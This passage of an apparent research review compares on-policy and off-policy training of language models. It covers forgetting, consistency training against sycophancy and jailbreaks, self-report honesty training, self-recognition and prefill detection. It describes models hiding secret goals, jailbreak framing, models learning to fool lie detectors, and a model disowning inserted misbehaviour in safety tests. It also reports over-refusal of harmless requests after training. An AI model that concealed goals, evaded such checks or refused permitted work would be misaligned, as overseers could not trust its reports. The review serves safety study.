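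They then chose settings for SFT and self-distillation by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones. The figures are percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| New task | SFT: gained | SFT: lost | Self-distillation: gained | Self-distillation: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

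Self-distillation was clearly better only on the bar exam. It tolerated a wider range of learning rates, which is somewhat useful to a developer who can't test every old skill. But it also caused severe forgetting when Joshi and colleagues set the rate too high.

This weakens the evidence from the self-distillation paper, which chose its settings by performance on the new task alone, and from Chen's main comparison, which used one learning rate per model. *RL's Razor* is less affected because it compared the best trade-offs from a range of learning rates and batch sizes.

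Studies disagree on whether gentler training hurts performance on the new task. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT on a model's own answers, the model forgot less but never caught up on the new task, even with more passes through the data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also reports that lowering the rate alone reduces accuracy on the new task. Joshi's smaller batches may explain part of the disagreement, since they allow more updates in the same number of passes.

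### When RL forgets too

RL may have seemed to preserve old skills partly because the new tasks were familiar. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Lai's tasks were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on five recent visual tasks in turn. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after training on each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%.

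A stable average score can also hide a large loss on one test. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that RL on a single visual task could cut a model's score on a counting test by up to 67%, while gains on other tests kept its overall average flat. In their version of the parity experiment, GRPO lowered accuracy on clothes from 88.7% to 16.7%. Their network had learned only clothes before RL began, whereas the network in *RL's Razor* had already learned some parity labels.

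That difference fits a simulation by Chen and colleagues that represents old and new skills as bell curves. When the target for the new skill was fairly near, RL moved the new-skill curve to it and left the old one intact, but RL began to cause forgetting as the distance grew. An on-policy method stays close to the starting model only if a good solution is nearby.

Luo and colleagues also question whether divergence on the new task is the right thing to measure. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

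B · √( H · KL(old‖new) / 2 )

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and the KL is the average per token on answers that the old model writes to old prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. Divergence on the new task can stand in for this quantity only if the old and new tasks are similar.

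Even divergence on old tasks doesn't always predict which model will forget more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that an RL-trained model kept more of its old skills than an SFT model despite diverging more on old-task prompts. This is consistent with Luo's result, which gives only an upper limit. The RL model kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the starting model used for chemistry questions, compared with 52% for the SFT model. The experiment used only one three-billion-parameter model, and RL training began from its SFT version, so RL may have restored some of what SFT had disrupted.

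## Training for consistency and for honesty about mistakes

Developers also train models to behave well when something in the prompt pushes them to behave badly. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a model's own text works better than fixed data for this training, and they got opposite results. In one, models were better at ignoring misleading additions to a prompt if they had trained on their own answers. In the other, GPT-4.1 learned to admit wrong answers, and it became honest in more situations when someone else had supplied those answers.

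### Ignoring a misleading cue

Sycophantic models agree with users who are wrong. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, for example by presenting a request for a phishing scam as a scene in a film. In both cases, the model usually responds well to the plain question or request. Consistency training teaches it to respond the same way when the prompt adds flattery, a wrong suggestion or jailbreak wording.

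Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this on Google's Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The model first answers the clean prompt, and SFT then trains it to give the same answer when the cue is present. The model writes these answers itself, but only once, before training, and in response to the clean prompt rather than the prompt with the cue that it trains on.

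With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks in one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also more often refused harmless requests that looked harmful. Irpan and colleagues point out that the method only extends behaviour the model already has, so a model that responds badly to the clean prompt would learn to respond badly every time. They removed such cases from their jailbreak data.

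They also tried SFT on answers from older models. For sycophancy, answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always gave worse results than the model's own. For jailbreaks, answers from the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini were sometimes better and sometimes worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the quality of the answers may have mattered more than which model wrote them.

### Scoring the model's own answers without the cue

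*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed answers with answers the student generates. This is self-distillation again, but here the extra text, the cue, is in the student's prompt. The student answers that prompt, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, scores the answer as a reply to the clean prompt.

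One prompt in their experiments contains a question about the effect of inflation on savings and the text "THE ANSWER IS C", although the right answer is D. Suppose the student gives "C" a probability of 0.6, and the teacher, whose prompt leaves out the suggestion, gives it 0.05. The penalty is ln(0.6/0.05), or 2.48, and the update makes "C" less likely. If the student has already written a long argument for C, the penalties may fall mainly on the tokens that began the argument, as with "48" in the distillation example.

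Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions and tested them on 6,000 others. The figures are the percentages of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Average | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 |

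The models chose the same wrong options about 5.7% of the time without a suggestion. Subtracting this baseline leaves an average effect of 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after SFT and 2.4 after on-policy training, so the relative advantage of on-policy training over SFT is larger than in the table's averages.

Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. For a harder test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on at least 94% of harmful requests against the untrained models. The on-policy models resisted more than 99% of the attacks on average. The abstract gives an average of 87% for SFT, but the results for the three models (83%, 88% and 100%) average 90%.

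SFT generally damaged other abilities more than on-policy training did. The abstract reports a 28-point loss on MATH-500 for an unspecified model, and losses in the jailbreak experiments varied widely. SFT lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 90.6% to 6.8%, while on-policy training lowered it only to 88.4%. But Qwen3-8B lost about 23 points with SFT and 22 with on-policy training, so training on a model's own answers did not always protect its other abilities.

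The learning rate may explain some of the damage from SFT. In the jailbreak experiments, it was ten times as high for SFT as for on-policy training, and Joshi and colleagues showed that forgetting can depend heavily on this setting. Faulty data is another possible cause. In the sycophancy experiments, SFT at first made gpt-oss-20b collapse because some examples taught it to skip its reasoning, and the researchers had to remove those examples.

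On-policy training also gave the student more information than SFT did. The SFT data for sycophancy had one answer per question, reused for every version of the wrong suggestion. The on-policy student wrote four new answers to each prompt, and the teacher scored every token. To isolate the effect of who wrote the text, the researchers could have trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own answers, as Piskorz and colleagues did. Early experiments by Baseten (2026), an AI infrastructure company, suggest that a model needs both detailed feedback and training on its own text.

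### Rewarding only the final choice

A model's answer to a clean prompt never mentions the cue, since the cue isn't there. SFT on these answers may therefore teach the model to stop mentioning the cue without teaching it to stop following it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, designed an on-policy method to avoid this. The model writes 128 answers to each version of a question, and a program counts how often it picks the wrong option that the cue suggests. The reward for an answer to the prompt with the cue is

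−(p − p₀) · (T − p)

where p is the share of answers that pick this option with the cue and p₀ the share without it. T is 1 if this particular answer picks it and 0 otherwise. If the shares are 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer gets +0.14. Once the two shares are equal, every reward is zero. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the model can mention the cue freely.

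Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that kind and five others. SFT worked better than on-policy training on the trained cue. On the other five, the two methods worked equally well for Llama, but only on-policy training reduced the cues' average effect on gpt-oss. The gpt-oss result agrees with Han's finding that on-policy training carries over better to new prompts.

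After SFT, the models mentioned the cue less often when they switched to the option it suggested. The on-policy method mostly avoided this drop, probably because it rewards only the final choice, although gpt-oss did mention the trained cue less often. Han's method is also on-policy, but its teacher isn't given the cue and would assign a low probability to any sentence about it, which should discourage the student from mentioning it. In one of Han's examples, however, gpt-oss still named the user's suggestion after training and rejected it.

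The on-policy method needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for SFT. But the model wrote 256 answers for each question, so training took more compute.

### Learning to admit a wrong answer

Self-report fine-tuning, the method behind the experiment with the opposite result, began as a way to find out whether a model is hiding something. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the user asks a factual question, the assistant answers, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Half of the first answers are wrong, and the loss covers both of the assistant's turns, so the model learns to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

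The researchers then gave the model tasks with a goal it was told to keep secret, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor. When they asked about it afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it rarely claimed to have one when there was none. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

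Most of this effect disappeared when Li and colleagues excluded the first answers from the loss, so that the model learned only to admit errors already in the conversation. It then revealed no details on any task. One likely reason is that models already answered the follow-up question correctly 99% of the time, so the model had little to learn. Training only on the first answers, half of them wrong, reduced this to 72%. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to give false answers makes the model less honest, which gives the training on admissions something to correct.

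The researchers conclude that a model must learn to admit errors it makes itself. They call the errors in their main experiment on-policy because the model learns to produce them during training. But the original GPT-4.1 would not normally have given these wrong answers, so they call the same method off-policy in a later experiment.

### The model's own errors or supplied ones

In a 2026 blog post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested whether GPT-4.1 could learn the same honesty from mistakes it already makes. They asked it a large set of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and kept those it answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time. They made two datasets with the same questions and the same wording for the admissions. One used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given, and the other used wrong options that it had never chosen.

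In the first test, the researchers put a right or wrong answer in the model's turn and told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake. They then asked the model whether the answer was truthful. The score was the percentage of wrong answers the model disowned minus the percentage of right answers it disowned, so a model that disowned everything would score zero. The model trained on supplied errors scored 48, while the model trained on its own errors scored 5, about the same as the model without this training. All three models reliably admitted mistakes when they weren't pressured to conceal them.

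The difference was larger in the tutoring tasks with secret goals. The model trained on supplied errors almost always admitted its goal under direct questioning, and it was the only model that reliably revealed the goal when asked open-ended questions.

But training on supplied errors made the model much less accurate. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the model trained on supplied errors was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own errors. The post gives the original model's error rate as essentially 0% in its introduction and 9% in its results section. The 9% is the better baseline because it comes with the measured results, and a model can miss a question it answered correctly before. Compared with that baseline, training on the model's own errors added about 2 percentage points, and training on supplied errors added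 39.

This is a weaker kind of on-policy training than Han's. GPT-4.1 wrote its errors before training and then learned from a fixed dataset, so the experiment is closer to SFT on the starting model's answers in the forgetting experiments. It tests whether it matters who wrote the errors, but not whether a model benefits from writing new answers as training changes it.

The result is also surprising given earlier work on lie detectors, which often fail on new kinds of lies. Anthropic considered whether the detectors fail because researchers train them on lies the model wouldn't tell. If the same were true of training models to admit errors, training on supplied errors should have worked worse than training on the model's own.

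### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues first tested whether training on the model's own errors worked poorly because the model believed them. Training it to disown an answer it thinks is right would not teach it to be honest. They built two datasets of the model's own errors, matched for difficulty. The model had given the wrong answer in 13% of its attempts on average in one dataset and 65% in the other. If belief were the problem, the errors it rarely made should have worked better. But the two datasets gave nearly the same result on the tutoring tasks, and both did much worse than supplied errors.

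The model trained on its own errors rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would never give, the same share as the model trained on supplied errors. This suggests that it had not learned only to reject its own answers. It was also better at rejecting its own kind of mistakes, the errors that GPT-4.1 does make (47% against 27%), but worse at revealing a secret goal.

Neither test is conclusive. The test of belief used few examples and one kind of task. The model also never gives the supplied answers itself, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote an error from the effect of the model not believing it at all. All the results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from one random seed, and the researchers could not examine the model's internal activity because OpenAI has not released its weights.

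An earlier result from Li and colleagues suggests that belief does matter. They used difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to say that this answer was false mostly failed to make it honest about secret goals. Much of the effect returned when they trained it to say that the answer was true, as it apparently believed.

These findings may be compatible if the model has to learn to disclose something it knows. Even if GPT-4.1 answers wrongly in only 13% of its attempts, it may not be lying when it does. When trained on supplied errors, it learns to write an answer that it has reason to think is false and then admit this. That is closer to admitting a secret goal, which the model knows because it is in the prompt. Li's other experiments fit this explanation. When the model learned only the admissions, adding an instruction to answer falsely before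 each wrong answer restored part of the effect.

### When training spreads to other behaviour

Consistency training starts from good behaviour that the model already shows on clean prompts. The model's own answers show which cues still mislead it, and the teacher corrects those answers. In self-report fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 already admitted mistakes when nothing discouraged it from doing so. Its own errors therefore included few examples of hiding something it knew, which was the behaviour that needed correcting.

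On-policy training can still teach a general rule. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only the user's question. Training covered medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, and the test covered animals, children and outdoor activities. On-policy training led to more safety warnings than SFT in two of three models and about as many in the third. The data covered many facts, and the teacher gave warnings in situations where the student often didn't.

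Another possible reason is that training on text the model would already have written changes it less, which limits both good and bad side effects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied a bad one: training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers with the same instruction in the prompt. They kept only answers with no word beginning with "a", because training a model on its own unfiltered output would have changed it very little.

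They then asked GPT-4.1 unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, again with the instruction in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In a similar experiment with two other models, training on their own text greatly reduced misaligned answers for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. Misaligned answers also became more common as the training text became less likely under the model being trained. This fits Chaurasia's results, in which supplied errors affected both honesty and factual accuracy more.

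But unlikely text doesn't always have wide effects. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on its own reasoning about whether a blogger was a man or a woman. Some examples ended in a wrong conclusion that the model had reached itself. In others, they kept the reasoning for the right answer but replaced the answer with the wrong one, producing text the model would rarely write. On questions about topics censored in China, neither kind of false example made the model more evasive or biased than true examples did.

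They then selected 34 persuasive but wrong arguments on which the model's internal activity often indicated the right answer. Training on these made its answers about censored topics slightly more biased, but didn't change its results on a test of lying under pressure. So training a model on falsehoods may not change its general honesty, even when its internal activity often indicates the truth. In self-report fine-tuning, the model also learned to answer a direct question about what it had just said, and the later questions about its secret goal were similar.

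A closer comparison would have a model tell its own lies under pressure and write new admissions throughout training. This would need a reliable way to judge the admissions, because a model rewarded by a flawed lie detector may learn to fool it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector reduced deception when the detector caught most lies, a strong KL penalty limited how much the model changed, and the training was off-policy. An honest teacher model could supply the feedback instead. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes such a design, in which a larger and a smaller model train on the same fixed examples of honesty, and the smaller model then teaches the larger one through on-policy distillation.

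## Do models recognise text they wrote themselves?

In the honesty experiments, GPT-4.1 learned different things from its own errors than from errors that researchers supplied. This doesn't show that it could tell which errors were its own, since the two sets also differed in how likely the model was to write them. G. and Lindsey studied that ability directly. In their main test, they look for signs of recognition in the model's confidence as it reads, without asking it anything.

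### Asking a model who wrote a text

Most earlier studies did ask models to identify their own text. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models had some ability to tell their own text from text by people and other models, and that models better at this also favoured their own answers more when judging. Other researchers could not reproduce the ability consistently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), another paper by Lindsey, reviews a study by Davidson and colleagues in which models simply chose whichever answer seemed best.

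G. and Lindsey describe a related disagreement about the cause. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it, which usually includes their own. But Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that predictability was a poor guide to which texts Llama-3-8B-Instruct claimed as its own. They also found a pattern of internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model claim or deny authorship.

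Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, showed ten models texts written by those same ten models and asked each model whether it had written them. Each model had written only one text in ten, so answering "no" every time would score 90%. The models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to name the author from a list, they did no better than chance, and at least 94% of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

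The models' reasoning suggests why. In one case, GPT-5 answered "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author because its reasoning assumed that GPT-5 had not been released. The answers therefore also depend on a model's beliefs about itself and its willingness to claim authorship, so a model may treat its own text differently from other text and still answer wrongly.

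### Confidence as a sign of recognition

Output entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p · ln p, summed over all possible next tokens

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If both have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69.

G. and Lindsey had five chat models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, presented as its own turns in a conversation, while the researchers recorded its average entropy. Every model was more confident (had lower entropy) on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model had written more predictable text than the rest, all five would have been most confident on that model's answers.

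The gap grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is like having a third fewer equally likely tokens to choose from. Each size class contained only two or three models, all much weaker than the strongest available.

Base models showed little or no gap. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B was about as uncertain when reading its chat version's answers as when reading other models' answers. The base model had written none of these answers, so this doesn't quite test self-recognition. But a base model from the OLMo 3 family also showed no gap when it read its own text.

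The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, with entropy three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy, but this comes from a broader comparison. The closest data in the paper are two comparisons, one between the assistant's turns in a conversation and the user's turns, which a small Qwen model wrote, and one between a model's chat answers and ordinary web pages. For Llama, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text, equivalent to choosing among almost six equally likely tokens. These texts differ in format, role and subject as well as author. The gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats is a better estimate of the effect of authorship, because all the answers were to the same questions in the same format.

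Even this gap doesn't require the model to represent itself as the author. A model with a habitual way of explaining vaccines can easily continue an explanation in that style, whoever wrote it. Another experiment suggests that familiar style may not be the full explanation. G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format the same but replaced Llama's turns with turns written by a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama's internal activity then represented entropy and surprise along almost unrelated directions. The network was therefore processing the two kinds of text differently, although Qwen's text probably differed in quality and style too.

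The effect also held during role-play. When all five models answered as pirates, each was still most confident on its own answers. Llama's entropy was lower when it read text under the same persona it had used to write it, and lowest when it used its default Assistant persona for both.

### Which training stages produced the gap

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful here because its developers released the model at each stage of training, along with the data. G. and Lindsey tested the 32-billion-parameter version with text presented as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, or without any chat formatting.

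The data sources matter because they show whether the model had trained on its own text by each stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two versions of the model: Think, a reasoning model, and Instruct, which answers directly. G. and Lindsey do not specify which one they tested. For Think, the stages were:

| Stage | Main source of the answers | Entropy on own text, compared with other models' text |
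|---|---|---|
| Base model | No post-training yet | About the same |
| SFT | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other two formats |
| DPO | Qwen3 32B (preferred) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | Lower in all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | Lower by a wider margin, especially outside the assistant's turn |

Instruct also learned from other models' answers during SFT and DPO. Its SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and used many answers from GPT-4.1. Its DPO data included pairs from the same two Qwen3 models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data also included 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 open models. By contrast, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the previous generation's developers included answers from early versions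 of the model they were training.

OLMo 3 was already more confident on its own text before the stage in which it trained on its own rollouts, so two off-policy methods were enough to produce this form of self-recognition. This is strong evidence that a model can respond differently to its own outputs without first training on them.

G. and Lindsey suggest two features of post-training that may matter more. Developers select the answers for their quality or because people prefer them. They also usually train the model only on the assistant's turns, which may make it especially confident in that role. Including such answers in the training data was apparently not enough, because Ettinger and colleagues had already put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later stages of the base model's training, without the chat format's special markers, and the base model showed no gap.

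The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to judge. Because it came last and no comparison model received the same amount of extra SFT or DPO, the wider gap could result from additional training of any kind. If G. and Lindsey used the Think version, that model's own text may also have contained long reasoning that the other models' answers lacked. They caution that on-policy reinforcement learning could still produce a different kind of recognition from the one they measured.

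### How surprise affects confidence

G. and Lindsey trace part of the gap to surprise, which is −ln p for a token the model gave probability p. When a model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, the average surprise of the next token equals the entropy of those probabilities. In text from another source, the average surprise can differ from the entropy.

To measure the effect, they took a fixed context, added one token and recorded how the model's entropy changed from H to H′. They repeated this with 20 different tokens, from the likeliest to quite unlikely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

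(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Here S is the added token's surprise, a is the model's sensitivity to unexpected tokens, and β is the change in entropy when the token is as surprising as expected. If the entropy H is 1 nat, S is 0.5, a is 0.2 and β is zero, entropy falls by 10%, to 0.9 nats. If β is −0.3 instead, it falls by 40%, to 0.6 nats.

The sensitivity a was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in conversation. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in conversation, where entropy fell even after a token of average surprise. The researchers took the conversation measurements at the start of the assistant's answer and the web-text measurements within passages. This difference in position may explain some of the result, since the first word of an answer can determine much of what follows.

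Part of the mechanism exists before post-training. When the base model generated text at a low temperature, a setting that favours likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on. G. and Lindsey propose that post-training sets off a cascade in which the model becomes more confident in the assistant's role, more of its tokens are therefore unsurprising, and reading those tokens makes it more confident still. Such a cascade could begin with SFT on another model's answers, because it only requires the model to become confident and then read what it wrote.

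They also tested whether surprise causes the change. Pushing Llama's internal activity towards the pattern associated with high surprise raised its output entropy, and pushing towards the low-surprise pattern lowered it. Llama also had patterns that tracked its entropy, but pushing along those changed the output by only about 0.04 nats in conversation. How the surprise signal changes the output is still unknown.

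### Choosing a topic before the first word

A chat model may become more certain about what it will discuss as well as about the next token. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, the chat model named fewer different topics than the base model and gave its most common one more often. This contrasts with the simulator view, in which a model playing twenty questions need not settle on an object. However, choosing the same food in most samples could reflect a strong preference rather than a plan made before the answer begins.

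Prefills provide a better test. The researchers started the answer with a few words such as "Haggis is", after either a request to describe haggis or the open request about food. The chat model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request in all eight cases. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the figure and abstract agree on this direction.) This fits the idea that the prefill conflicted with a topic the model had already chosen. Having more to write about after an open request is unlikely to explain the result alone, because the base model showed the opposite pattern.

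### Reporting a prefill

In another experiment, G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. Llama had to answer a question and then report whether they had.

As a transformer reads each token, it stores information that it can use when processing later ones. The researchers overwrote the stored information for the user's question with information from a related question. For example, they prefilled an answer about haggis after the open request about food, and Llama correctly reported that the answer was prefilled. They then replaced the stored information for that request with information from a request about haggis, which matched the answer. Across five such cases, the probability that Llama would report a prefill was between 56% and 99% before the replacement. Afterwards, it was below 1% in four cases and 16% in the other.

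The reverse also worked. When Llama had freely chosen a food, replacing the open request with the one about haggis could make it falsely report a prefill. This happened in all eight cases, though in three of them only at some of the points in the answer where the researchers tried the replacement.

Both changes worked even when the researchers made them after Llama had finished its answer, just before it judged that answer. So Llama seems to compare its answer with the stored request only when it needs to report. In one unedited example, it correctly reported a prefill, explaining that the opening was more poetic than its usual tone. Such an explanation may be incomplete, because the overwriting experiments reversed the verdict without changing a word of the answer.

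The researchers then split the effect of the overwriting into the part that lay along the patterns of internal activity that track surprise and entropy, and everything else. The first part left Llama's verdict unchanged, while the second changed it as much as the full overwriting had. The verdict therefore depended on a different pathway from the one that links surprise to confidence. This may resolve the disagreement about predictability, because a model's preference for its own text could depend on how easily it predicts that text, while its statements about authorship depend on something else.

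A companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written certain one-sentence news summaries, shown outside the conversations that produced them. For summaries it had written, the model put the probability at 0.85 to 0.88. For famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, it put the probability close to zero, even though it predicted their text with very low entropy. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't lead the model to claim to have written a text.

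Llama was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries as it was about its own. It seems to have recognised text that it could have written, rather than remembered what it wrote. When Llama wrote summaries under various personas, the default Assistant identified 89% of the librarian's as its own but only 5% of the pirate's. Across 22 personas, it identified fewer summaries as its own when its entropy on them exceeded the writing persona's entropy by a wider margin.

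### What prefill detection means for safety tests

Many experiments, including Tsui's on self-correction and Chaurasia's on honesty, depend on prefilling, or putting words in a model's turn. Safety researchers also use prefills to test whether a model will continue misbehaviour that it appears to have started. If the model recognises that it didn't write the prefill, it may behave well for that reason, and researchers would then learn less about what it would do after misbehaving on its own.

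In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured this with harmless preferences, such as coffee or tea. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text that favoured the other option, let the model continue and asked whether all the earlier text was its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an unaltered answer. Four of the eight models tested detected almost none.

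These rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. Under the most favourable conditions, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But when it explained how it detected such insertions, it nearly always cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible reasoning marker that it rarely uses for casual questions. The marker was there because the researchers could not edit the model's hidden reasoning. Much of this apparent self-recognition may therefore have come from noticing a side effect of the method.

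The odds that Opus 4.5 would detect inserted text also rose almost fivefold when another model reworded the text but kept its argument. Rewording had little consistent effect on whether models returned to their usual preference, which depended mostly on whether the inserted text disagreed with that preference. Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual choice without identifying the text as foreign, so a low detection rate doesn't mean that the inserted text had its intended effect.

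In longer software tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, whether or not they had done it. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all of the work, including most of its own successful runs. In some transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to another model's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and removing them changed how often it claimed the messages as its own.

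The most worrying result for safety testing is that when the inserted text showed serious misbehaviour, Opus 4.5 said that 88% of the transcripts were not its own. This is difficult to interpret because the researchers had no examples of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this badly by itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny writing such text when it had. It may deny having written harmful text regardless of who wrote it.

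Models rarely mention inserted text unless asked about it. When Wang and colleagues replaced earlier turns in ordinary conversations and asked the model to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever pointed out the change. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model has accepted a prefill just because it doesn't object. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection separately from changes in behaviour and making prefills more realistic. In their experiments, models had more trouble detecting inserted text that imitated a few of their own answers.

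## Detecting and reporting internal states

A model that recognises a prefill can read the text it is judging. Concept injection is a stricter test because researchers change the model's internal activity without changing the prompt, then ask whether the model notices. If on-policy training gives a model knowledge of itself, that knowledge might show up in this test. In other experiments, researchers ask a model to predict what it would do in a given situation.

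### The concept-injection test

For each token a network reads, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded Claude models' activations after a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average for requests about other words. This left a vector v that roughly represents bread. To inject the concept, Lindsey added a multiple of the vector at one layer while the model read the question and wrote its reply:

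new activations = old activations + α · v

Here α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. An answer counted only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and noticed the thought before mentioning the word. The last condition excluded cases where the model wrote an out-of-place word, read it back and inferred that something was wrong. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, and then changed its answer.

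With the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In some failures, the concept affected the answer without the model noticing. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Naming the concept is less impressive, since adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. The model's "yes" is harder to explain, because nothing about bread makes "yes" a better answer to this question.

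### Why a yes needs a control

Lindsey tested whether injection makes a model more likely to say yes to anything, which could explain a "yes" to the introspective question. Injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no" did not make it say yes more often. This result may not hold for every model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Victor Godet in which injection pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much on control questions as on the introspective one.

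A model's claim to detect an injected thought also means little if it makes the same claim when nothing was injected. The released Claude models made no false claims in 100 control trials. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in 42% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials. That 40% was higher than Opus 4.1's success rate, but Gemma's answers carried no information about whether an injection had happened.

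Macar and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the detection rate, so a model that always says yes or always says no scores zero.

### The ability appears with DPO

Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of training. The base and SFT versions often claimed injections that had not happened and could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. The SFT version scored −11.5 percentage points. The DPO version, which scored +9.8, was the first to make almost no false claims while still detecting some injections.

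To find out which part of DPO was responsible, they went back to the SFT version and trained it in different ways on the same 5,000 pairs of answers from OLMo's public dataset:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with the preference labels shuffled | +0.6 |
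| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |

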